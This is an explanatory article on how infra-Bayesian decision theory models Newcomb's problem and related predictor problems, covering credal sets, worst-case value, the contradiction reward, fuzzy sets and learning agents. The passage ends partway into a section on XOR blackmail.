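# Infra-Bayesian beliefs and Newcomb-like predictors: pseudocausality and the case for one-boxing

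## Background: predictors, priors and worst-case beliefs

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief, learning and decision for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) introduced it in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with one probability distribution and picks the course of action with the highest expected reward under it. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and ranks each course of action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

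Kosoy and Appel built infra-Bayesianism for machine learning, but it also bears on an older dispute in philosophy about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the theory solves at least a very large class of such problems with full mathematical formality.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor, usually called Omega, forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The person knows all of this and cares only about the money.

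| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what an act causes. When the person chooses, the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and the choice can't change that. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so the person should take both boxes, however likely the opaque box is to be full.

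Evidential decision theory instead weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the expected values for someone who is 95% confident in the prediction. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so one-boxing has the higher expected value when p exceeds 0.5005.

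Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who took one box nearly always left with $1,000,000. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying the ticket did not make them rich. On their account, the successful one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was inside. The textbook also gives a case where evidential reasoning looks weakest. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is still evidence of the gene, so an evidential agent who enjoys smoking gives it up, with no benefit to their health.

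Kosoy says in the interview that an agent following the classical theories would often commit itself in advance to the profitable behaviour if it could, but it has no internal way to do so. Updateless decision theory is meant to solve this problem by having the agent follow whatever plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. According to Kosoy, nobody had fully defined this idea mathematically before infra-Bayesianism.

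### Policies, environments and priors

The theory uses vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about agents that learn from the results of their actions. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), by the mathematician Brittany Gelb, illustrates the definitions with a bird that can step on any of three levers, each of which delivers seeds with its own probability. At every time step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. A history is the finite sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history. "Always step on Lever 3" is a policy, and so is "step on whichever lever has the best record so far". A policy also covers histories that never occur, and several of the puzzles depend on those histories.

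An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the same setup, with a reward accompanying each observation. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, and therefore the agent's expected reward. For convenience, rewards range from 0 to 1. Gelb uses losses, where loss is 1 minus reward, so minimizing the largest expected loss is the same as maximizing the smallest expected reward.

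The agent does not know which environment it is in. A prior is its starting assignment of probabilities to the environments it considers. One of Gelb's examples adapts a toy problem by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. In one environment, going left on the first move leads to heaven forever (reward 1 at every step) and going right leads to hell forever (reward 0). In the other environment, the directions are reversed. An agent that assigns probability 0.4 to the first environment and 0.6 to the second should go right, for an expected reward of 0.6 per step rather than 0.4. After its first observation, it can use Bayes' rule to work out which environment it is in.

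Infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic, meaning that they assign a single action to each history rather than a probability distribution over actions. An agent can still randomize, but only through an action such as running a random number generator, which counts as part of the environment. Appel and Kosoy (2020), writing as Diffractor and Vanessa in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, explain that a policy with built-in randomness requires a source of random bits that nothing in the environment can read or tamper with, which an agent facing a mind-reader may not have.

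### Why a predictor does not fit

An environment in this sense responds to the agent's actions, whereas Omega responds to its policy. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* therefore defines a Newcombian problem as a function that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns a distribution over the next observation. In Newcomb's problem, this function maps the one-boxing policy to "receive $1,000,000" and the two-boxing policy to "receive $1,000". When the second box is opaque, an ordinary environment that paid these amounts for the corresponding actions would give the same results, because a policy there consists of a single act. If both boxes are transparent, Omega can fill the second box according to what the agent would do on seeing it empty, even if the agent never sees it empty. An ordinary environment can't represent that dependence because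 its only inputs are the actual history and the actual action.

The other difficulty is realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. When it holds, a Bayesian agent's predictions provably converge on what actually happens. But the agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. A predictor that can simulate the agent is at least as complex as the agent, so an environment containing that predictor can't be among the hypotheses. Kosoy also describes this as a paradox of self-reference, since an agent with a perfect model of itself could look up its next decision and then do the opposite. Without realizability, the convergence guarantee no longer applies, and the guarantees that replace it require strong assumptions, such as that the world settles into a stable statistical pattern.

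The same problem can arise without Omega. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself fall outside the class, in which case at least one player faces an opponent they had ruled out. The usual remedy is to assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only that the agent does about as well as the best strategy on some list. Kosoy and Pathak note that this guarantee is usually impossible to achieve in reinforcement learning with a realistic amount of data.

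### Credal sets and worst-case value

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but allows each hypothesis to leave some things unspecified. Its basic tool is the credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45, Kosoy's example in the interview.

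Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads lies in that interval, and the agent has no grounds for favouring one value over another. A bet that pays 1 on heads has an expected reward between 0.3 and 0.45, so its worst-case value is 0.3. The same bet on tails has an expected reward between 0.55 and 0.7, so its worst-case value is 0.55. The agent bets on tails, which has the higher expected reward at every value in the interval. If the agent is also offered a sure reward of 0.6, it takes that instead, because 0.6 exceeds the worst-case value of betting on tails. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over the interval would still bet on tails, because they put the chance of heads at 0.375 and so value the bet at 0.625.

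In general, if C is the credal set and π a policy, the agent chooses π to maximize

V(π) = min over P in C of E<sub>P,π</sub>[reward],

where the expectation is the average reward when the agent follows π and chance follows P. Appel and Kosoy give the name Murphy to whatever force picks the worst member of the set. Murphy is a device for stating a guarantee. If no adversary exists, the agent gets at least V(π) and probably more.

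Maximizing worst-case expected value can make hedging better than either bet alone. Suppose the coin's chance of heads can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A full stake on heads or on tails has a worst-case expected value of 0.3, but half a stake on each pays 0.5 however the coin lands. An agent with a single distribution would never strictly prefer the split to both bets, because the split's expected value is the average of theirs.

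It also matters that the minimum applies to whole policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses a case from Adam Elga in which someone offers two bets in turn on a coin of entirely unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet alone has a worst case of −10, so a cautious agent that judges them separately refuses both and gets nothing. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga argued from this that beliefs should be sharp probabilities, because he thought no rule for choosing with sets of probabilities could rule out refusing both bets. He later conceded that some rules can. Maximizing the worst case over complete policies rules it out here, because accepting both scores 5 and refusing both scores 0.

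Keeping to the best policy gets harder once the agent starts making observations. In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, naming the side that came up earns 1 and naming the other side earns 0. In the second, if the coin landed tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. Before the toss, the policy of always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while reporting the coin truthfully is worth 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Always saying "tails" therefore has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.25.

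If the coin lands heads and the agent discards everything to do with the tails branch, each answer earns 0 in one of the two environments. Both answers then look equally bad, and the agent loses its original reason for saying "tails". Appel and Kosoy instead carry forward the expected reward that each environment had already secured on the tails branch, 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second, and keep the heads branch at its original weight of one half. Saying "tails" then scores the smaller of 0.5 + 0 and 0.25 + 0.5, which is 0.5. Saying "heads" scores the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.25 + 0, which is 0.25. These scores are the same as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan. The calculation requires an affine measure, which is slightly more general than a probability distribution. It pairs a measure that need not sum to one with a constant that records reward already guaranteed.

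### A prior over sets

Each credal set corresponds to one hypothesis, which Kosoy advises reading as a property that the world might have. For example, if the world is an endless string of bits, the hypothesis might be "every even-numbered bit is 0". The matching set contains every distribution on which the even bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the odd bits. The hypothesis would still be true even if the odd bits followed a rule that no computer can calculate.

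Filan asked why a Bayesian could not get the same effect by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that any average is again a single distribution, so it gives definite predictions about the odd bits. Since the agent can only work with distributions it can compute, it ends up certain that the whole world is computationally simple. Kosoy calls this belief dogmatic and false. With a set, the agent can make definite predictions about the simple part of the world without making any about the rest. This also weakens the realizability assumption, because the true environment only has to lie inside one of the sets, rather than be one of the hypotheses itself.

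The agent places an ordinary prior over these hypotheses. Suppose it gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it is between 0.6 and 0.9. A bet on tails has a worst-case value of 0.55 under the first and 0.1 under the second, so its overall value is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. A bet on heads has an overall value of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The agent takes the minimum within each hypothesis but the usual weighted average across them, which is relevant to the criticism that the approach is too pessimistic.

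The prior also allows the agent to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem of "belief inertia" for anyone who works with one very wide set. If the probability of a hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1, it can still be anything in that range after the agent updates every member of the set on new evidence. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by shifting weight between narrower sets as evidence comes in.

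Regret measures how well an agent learns, as the gap between the reward it collects and some benchmark. Kosoy and Pathak study a repeated game in which an adversary secretly chooses a true hypothesis at the start. In every round the learner picks an option, the adversary picks any distribution that the hypothesis permits for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. The benchmark is the best worst-case value available to someone who knows the hypothesis but not the adversary's moves. For a class of problems with linear structure, they proved that an efficient algorithm keeps total regret over T rounds to roughly the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. They also proved that several small extensions of the class are NP-hard, which rules out an efficient algorithm for them unless P = NP.

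Worst-case reasoning also makes it possible to model Omega. Murphy chooses an environment from the set knowing the agent's whole policy, so the policy can influence which environment the agent meets, even though each environment responds only to actions. Appel and Kosoy use this by building a different prediction of the agent's policy into each environment and giving the best possible reward to any action that proves the prediction wrong. They also replace sets of environments with belief functions. A belief function maps each policy to the set of measures over histories that the agent considers possible under that policy. Two different sets of environments can be impossible to tell apart whatever the agent does, and a belief function ignores such differences.

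### Where the framework came from

Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi coined the term "credal set" and rejected the suspicion that such sets only reflect muddled thinking. He argued in 1985 that on some evidence "a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around these sets in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), and the field is now called imprecise probabilities.

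Kosoy and Pathak point out that the rule of maximizing the lowest expected utility follows from natural axioms on preferences. It also fits a well-known pattern in how people bet. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. The worst-case rule supports both. In the worst case, red wins with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 0, while "blue or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and "red or yellow" with probability 1/3. The fact that people choose this way doesn't show that it is rational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia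 of Philosophy also reports a rival explanation, that they suspect whoever is offering the bet of having rigged it.

Kosoy had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when the idea for infra-Bayesianism came, and says in the interview that the new parts were connecting it to reinforcement learning and then generalizing the sets. According to the 2020 introduction, Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and filled out the proofs. The posts that followed in August 2020 contained the first full treatment of predictors, and a reformulation appeared in April 2021. In a later comment on the 2020 introduction, one of the two wrote that the special reward for wrong predictions had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows from the mathematics when it is set up elegantly.

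The 2020 posts are difficult to read, and a note at the top of the introduction now describes their notation as obsolete and refers newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. The first four of that sequence's five parts cover the motivation, classical reinforcement learning, credal sets, and decision processes whose transitions are described by credal sets. The fifth applies the theory to Newcomb's problem and related problems, and ends with a theorem relating the infra-Bayesian agent's best policy to the best policy for the original problem under a condition called pseudocausality.

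## Newcomb's problem: how a set of possible predictions leads to one-boxing

Worst-case reasoning alone leads to taking both boxes. The infra-Bayesian agent takes only one because Appel and Kosoy have it compute the worst case over a particular set.

### The bare set

Suppose the agent treats the contents of the opaque box as an ordinary unknown. The agent's set then has two members, one with the box full and one with the box empty. In the worst case, one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

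Two-boxing also comes out ahead under any mixture of the two members. If the box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing leads by $1,000 at every q, so its minimum, average and maximum over any range of q are also $1,000 higher. For example, an agent that knew q to lie between 0.9 and 1 and judged each policy by its minimum would value one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $901,000. This is the causal decision theorist's argument in another form, and it works whenever the agent uses the same range of q for both policies.

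If Omega is a perfect predictor, the range should depend on the agent's policy. The box is certain to be full if the agent one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. The agent therefore needs a set whose worst member changes with its policy.

### One environment for each prediction

To represent Omega with ordinary environments, Appel and Kosoy fix the policy in advance. A function of two variables, f(x, y), becomes a family of functions of y alone if we fix x at each of its possible values in turn. In the same way, Omega's behaviour becomes a family of ordinary environments if we fix the policy that Omega expects. For Newcomb's problem, the construction goes as follows:

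1. List the agent's policies. With an opaque box there are only two, one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. For each policy, write down an environment in which Omega has predicted that policy and has filled the box or left it empty accordingly. The policy written into the environment is its hard-coded prediction.
3. If the agent acts as predicted, pay it whatever is in the boxes it takes. If it acts against the prediction, return the contradiction outcome, which counts as the best possible reward.
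4. Take the convex hull of these environments, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. Here it consists of the two environments and every weighted mixture of them.

The whole set is a single hypothesis in the agent's prior, and it amounts to the claim that Omega predicts perfectly. Dividing every payoff by $1,001,000 puts the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Omega predicted one-boxing (box full) | Omega predicted two-boxing (box empty) | Worst case |
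|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.999 | 1 (contradiction) | 0.999 |
| Take both boxes | 1 (contradiction) | 0.001 | 0.001 |

One-boxing has the better worst case, so the agent takes one box.

Murphy, the imagined adversary, picks the environment that is worst for the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes, a correct prediction yields 0.999 and a wrong one yields 1. If it two-boxes, a correct prediction yields 0.001 and a wrong one yields 1. Murphy therefore picks the correct prediction in both cases. A wrong prediction never lowers the worst case, because no payoff from the boxes can exceed that of the contradiction outcome. The agent therefore compares only the two cases in which Omega is right, although neither environment contains a mechanism that makes Omega right.

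The only entry in this table that differs from the bare set is the one for taking a single empty box, which rises from 0 to 1. Taking both boxes when the opaque box is full was already worth 1 on this scale, because $1,001,000 is the largest possible payoff. The old value of 0 made one-boxing look bad in the bare set, and with the new value two-boxing is no longer better in every column. A two-boxer can object that changing this entry assumes the conclusion. The defence is that a perfect predictor rules out the event this entry describes, so its old value should not have affected the decision.

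The mixtures from step 4 don't affect the result. If Murphy uses the "one-boxing" prediction with probability q and the "two-boxing" prediction otherwise, a one-boxer's expected reward is 0.999q + (1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1. A two-boxer's is q + 0.001(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0. Both are linear in q, so no mixture gives a lower expected reward than the worse of the two original environments.

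### Why the parts have to fit together

The contradiction outcome helps only an agent that uses the minimum. If the agent instead used a single probability distribution over Omega's predictions, with more than about 0.999 on "one-boxing", then under the payoffs in the table it would take both boxes to get the contradiction outcome. An agent that uses the minimum can't count on a contradiction, because the set always contains an environment in which Omega predicted correctly.

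The reward for a contradiction must also be high. If a wrong prediction counted as the worst possible reward, each policy would score 0 in one of the two environments, so both worst cases would be 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either policy. An optimistic agent, which ranks policies by their best case, needs contradictions to have a low reward instead. If they are worth 0, its best case is 0.999 for one-boxing and 0.001 for two-boxing, so it one-boxes too. Newcomb's problem therefore gives no special support to pessimism. Appel and Kosoy use the minimum because it provides a guarantee, which a best-case value can't.

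The construction also depends on the agent's policies being deterministic. Suppose the agent could one-box with probability p using a private coin, while the hard-coded predictions remained "one-boxing" and "two-boxing". Any p strictly between 0 and 1 would then give it some chance of contradicting whichever prediction Murphy picked. If a contradiction were worth infinite reward, as in the 2020 posts, every such policy would have infinite value, and the agent would randomize for no good reason. With a contradiction worth 1, a tiny distortion remains. The best p is about 0.999, and the agent overestimates this policy's value enough to rank it about one dollar above plain one-boxing.

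This is another reason for Appel and Kosoy to put all randomness in the environment, where Omega can predict the decision to flip a coin like any other action. The modeller must then decide what Omega puts in the box when it foresees a coin flip. The original problem does not specify this, although in some versions Omega leaves the box empty.

### A predictor that is right 99% of the time

Philosophers usually describe Omega as very reliable rather than perfect. The construction can allow for this if the hard-coded policy represents what Omega reads in the agent, and Omega then makes random errors in acting on that reading. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) uses a predictor of this kind, which has access to the agent's policy but predicts only with a given accuracy.

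Suppose the accuracy is 99%. In the environment where Omega has read "one-boxing", the box is full with probability 0.99, so an agent that one-boxes expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. In the environment where Omega has read "two-boxing", the box is full with probability 0.01, so an agent that two-boxes expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Acting against what Omega has read is still a contradiction.

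| | Omega read one-boxing (box full 99% of the time) | Omega read two-boxing (box full 1% of the time) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.989 | 1 (contradiction) | 0.989 |
| Take both boxes | 1 (contradiction) | 0.011 | 0.011 |

An ordinary error by Omega must not count as a contradiction. The hypothesis allows a 1% chance that Omega errs, in which case a one-boxer finds the box empty and receives $0. If the modeller treated that event as a contradiction, it would score 1 instead of 0, and one-boxing would appear to be worth 0.999 when its true expected reward is 0.989. Only events that are impossible under the hypothesis count as contradictions, which here means a mismatch between the agent's policy and the policy that Omega has read.

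For any accuracy α, the worst-case values equal the evidential decision theorist's expected values, so one-boxing again wins when α exceeds 0.5005.

Aryal and colleagues use smaller stakes, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and they let the agent one-box with any probability p. Their predictor reads p itself and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 1, this equals p, so Omega predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it. At α = 0.5, it equals 0.5 whatever the agent's policy. The agent expects $10 times this probability, plus $1 times its own chance of two-boxing, which comes to

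p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α dollars.

The expression is linear in p, so the best policy is p = 1 when α is above 0.55 and p = 0 when it is below. When α is exactly 0.55, every p is worth $5.50. Randomizing never beats the better pure policy, and it carries no spurious bonus here because Omega reads the probability itself. In general, one-boxing is best when α exceeds (1 + s/b)/2, where s is the sum in the transparent box and b is the prize in the opaque one. With s = $1,000 and b = $1,000,000, the threshold is again 0.5005.

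Aryal and colleagues say that the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas an evidential agent misrepresents the causal structure and only happens to choose well. Newcomb's problem can't settle that, because each pure policy has the same value under both theories, however accurate the predictor is. The agents do differ in what they need to know. An evidential agent works out the probability that the box is full given that it one-boxes, which is undefined if the agent is already certain that it will two-box. The infra-Bayesian agent never assigns a probability to its own choice, so it can evaluate a policy that it is sure to reject.

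### The same model with states and transitions

Gelb's post on Newcombian problems gives a recipe that works for any such problem and for repeated play. Its basic object is what Gelb calls a contribution, a measure θ that assigns each outcome x a weight θ(x), where the weights sum to at most 1. If they sum to less than 1, the difference is the probability of a logical contradiction.

Gelb calculates expected loss by multiplying each outcome's weight by its loss and adding up the results. Missing mass adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as zero loss. Since reward is 1 minus loss, the expected reward is

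Σ θ(x) r(x) + (1 − Σ θ(x)),

where r(x) is the reward for outcome x. The second term gives the missing mass a reward of 1. For example, a measure might put weight 0.6 on receiving $1,000,000 and 0.3 on receiving $1,000, which leaves 0.1 missing. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.70. The special reward for contradictions is now part of how the agent calculates expectations, and nobody has to add it to the environment as an extra event.

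A hypothesis becomes a closed, convex set of these measures. Gelb also requires that if a set contains a measure, it contains every measure with the same or less weight on each outcome. Removing weight can only raise the expected reward, so these additional measures never determine the worst case. Because of this requirement, every set contains the zero measure, which has no weight on anything, and Gelb can describe the sets as fuzzy. The degree to which a probability distribution belongs to a set is the largest number by which the distribution can be multiplied and still be in the set. In an ordinary credal set, this degree can only be 0 or 1.

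The model itself is a variant of the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework in which the agent acts on a hidden state and receives observations that may reveal only part of it. In Gelb's variant, each state is a pair consisting of a policy and the observations so far in the current round. The policy is the hard-coded prediction. At the start of a round there are no observations, and the set allows any policy, with no probabilities attached. After each action, one of three rules applies:

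- If the action agrees with the policy in the state and the round is not over, the policy stays the same. The problem's own description of Omega gives the distribution of the next observation.
- If the action disagrees with the policy and the round is not over, the only possible result is the zero measure. All the weight on that branch disappears.
- If the round is over, the state resets. There are no observations, and any policy is again possible.

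If the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, its action matches the prediction in the state "one-boxing, no observations", and it receives $1,000,000 with certainty. Starting from the state "two-boxing, no observations", the action contradicts the prediction and the weight vanishes. The worst case is therefore $1,000,000. If the agent two-boxes, the weight vanishes starting from the first state, and the agent receives $1,000 starting from the second. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. Gelb does not need to define a loss for $1,001,000, because the agent never observes that payoff.

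The third rule matters only for repeated play. It lets Murphy choose a new hard-coded prediction each round, so if an agent changes its behaviour between rounds, the prediction changes too.

As Gelb points out, the finished model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. A modeller could have written that environment down at the start, but with the longer method they only have to describe how Omega treats each policy, and the same three rules produce the model. These rules also cover problems that no ordinary environment can represent, such as the version with two transparent boxes. The opaque-box version is also easy because it automatically satisfies the pseudocausality condition. The agent makes a single decision, so any wrong prediction is certain to be revealed.

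The recipe is a definition and would be a poor way to store a model in memory. With two actions and two observations, a policy for a three-step round must choose an action for each of seven possible observation sequences, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies. A ten-step round has 2<sup>1023</sup> policies. A practical agent would need a much more compact description of the predictor.

### Why a contradiction counts as the best reward

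Giving the maximum reward for an impossible event looks arbitrary, and Appel and Kosoy first introduced it to get the right behaviour. One justification is that adding a constraint to a set can only remove members, so the minimum over the set cannot fall. Suppose a bet pays 1 if a coin lands heads. If the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, the bet's worst-case value is 0.3. If the agent learns that the chance is at least 0.6, the value rises to 0.6. If it then adds the constraint that the chance is at most 0.5, no distribution satisfies all the constraints, so the set is empty.

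The minimum of a set (strictly, its infimum) is the greatest number that no member falls below. An empty set has no members, so every number on the scale meets this condition, and the set's minimum is the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 1. If rewards can be any real number, it is infinity, which is why the 2020 posts could treat a contradiction as infinitely good.

A worst-case value of 0.6 is a guarantee that the agent expects at least 0.6 if the hypothesis is true. When a hypothesis and a policy can't both hold, any such guarantee is trivially true, because the hypothesis is never true when the agent follows that policy. The hypothesis therefore places no limit on how well the policy can do, although the agent will never collect the reward of 1.

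In the April 2021 reformulation, Appel derived the rule from how an agent updates on its own policy. The derivation starts with a belief about the whole world, including the agent's policy. For Newcomb's problem, this belief is a set containing two distributions and their mixtures. The agent is certain to be a one-boxer and receive $1,000,000 under the first distribution, and certain to be a two-boxer and receive $1,000 under the second. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent updates both distributions on the statement "my policy is to one-box".

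As in the earlier coin example, the update keeps the part of each distribution that agrees with the new information and converts the rest into a constant. There, the constant was the reward already secured on the tails branch, which the agent still cared about. The part of a distribution in which the agent has a different policy is another matter, and the update rule has to assign it some value. There are three obvious choices:

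| Value given to the part where the agent has another policy | Worst case for one-boxing | Worst case for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reward the agent gets there | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With the first choice, each policy gets 0 from the distribution that rules it out, and that 0 becomes its worst case. With the second choice, the update changes nothing, so the first distribution still contributes 0.999 and the second still contributes 0.001, whichever policy the agent evaluates. Only the third choice lets the agent compare policies, and it exactly reproduces the table of hard-coded predictions.

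Appel's argument for the third choice does not rely on Newcomb's problem. Suppose a set contains two distributions, which give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the expected reward if the event occurs is 0.5 under both. The agent then updates on the event. If the remainder counts as 0, the distributions score 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The worst case comes from the distribution that gave the event a probability of 0.2, so distributions that predicted the event worse have more influence. If the remainder counts as 1, the scores are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the worst case comes from the distribution that gave the event a probability of 0.8, as it should.

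There is also a formal reason. Appel defines an operation that leaves outcomes consistent with the new information unchanged and replaces all others with a contradiction. Appel proves that this operation is identical to the update that gives the remainder a value of 1.

The derivation makes the contradiction outcome less ad hoc, but it still requires the right starting set. For each policy, the set must contain a distribution that gives probability 1 to the agent having that policy. In Appel's terms, the agent must be radically uncertain about its own choice. If every distribution in the set made one-boxing unlikely, the constant would be large in all of them, and one-boxing would look good regardless of its consequences.

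### What follows for a learning agent

Gelb concludes that if a learning agent has this model among its hypotheses, it must converge to one-boxing to achieve low regret when it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The benchmark is 0.999 per round and a two-boxing round earns 0.001, so each such round adds 0.998, or $999,000, to the total regret. An agent that two-boxes 10 times in 1,000 rounds has an average regret of about 0.01 per round. The average can shrink towards zero only if the share of two-boxing rounds does too. Low regret is compatible with some early two-boxing, and even with endless exceptions if they become rare enough.

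The agent can include the model among its hypotheses without being sure of it. Suppose it also considers the bare set, under which the box may be full or empty in any round regardless of its policy. It could take one box until it finds that box empty, then take both boxes in every later round. If Omega is a perfect predictor, the box is never empty and the agent one-boxes forever with no regret. If the bare set is true, two-boxing would have guaranteed $1,000 per round. The agent does better than this while the box is full, falls at most $1,000 short in the round where the box is empty, and then collects at least the guaranteed amount. Its total shortfall therefore never exceeds $1,000, however long the game lasts. With a fallible predictor, a single empty box would be weak evidence, and the agent would need a statistical test.

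Even in a single round, the agent needs very little confidence in the predictor to one-box. Suppose it gives the perfect-predictor hypothesis weight w and the bare set weight 1 − w. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000w dollars, because it guarantees nothing under the bare set. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 under either hypothesis, so the agent one-boxes when w exceeds 0.001. If w is 0, it two-boxes, and the theory does not require it to consider a predictor.

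Ordinary learning methods can fail at the repeated game. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and co-authors showing that agents that learn a value for each action can converge only to "ratifiable" policies when the environment responds to their policy. A policy is ratifiable if it remains best once the predictor expects it. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent facing a box that is already full would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes.

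Suppose a learner one-boxes in 95% of rounds and explores by two-boxing in the other 5%, chosen at random. Omega knows these percentages but can't foresee the individual random choices, so it fills the box in 95% of rounds regardless of what the learner does in each one. One-boxing rounds pay $950,000 on average and two-boxing rounds pay $951,000. The learner concludes that two-boxing is better and does it more often, so Omega fills the box less often. Both averages fall, with two-boxing always $1,000 ahead, until the learner two-boxes in nearly every round and earns little more than $1,000 each time.

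The failure depends on Omega being unable to predict when the learner explores. If Omega could foresee every choice, the learner would receive $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxed and $1,000 whenever it two-boxed, and it would soon learn to one-box. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this failure by comparing whole policies, each paired with the prediction that goes with it, instead of comparing actions while holding the mixture of full and empty boxes fixed.

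Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is only weak evidence for the broader claim about such problems that Kosoy makes in the AXRP interview, because evidential decision theory handles this version equally well.

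## XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging: where the agent departs from evidential decision theory

A reader of an informal introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that its treatment of Newcomb's problem seemed to be evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega predicts wrongly, and that the special reward for contradictions merely hid those credences. The introduction's author agreed that the two methods coincide on Newcomb's problem but replied that they give different answers on other problems, such as counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must decide whether to pay for a benefit that it already knows it won't receive.

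XOR blackmail is a second test of this reply. In that problem the evidential agent pays and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Their choices are reversed in counterfactual mugging, so a general willingness to pay can't explain both differences.

### XOR blackmail

A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can perfectly predict what the owner would do on receiving a letter. In the letter, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and states that exactly one of the following is true:

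- There are no termites, and you will pay.
- There are termites, and you will not pay.

The blackmailer sends the letter if this statement is true and otherwise sends nothing. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for "exactly one of these".) The owner's policy therefore determines when a letter arrives:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | Letter arrives, owner loses $1,000 | No letter, owner loses $1,000,000 |
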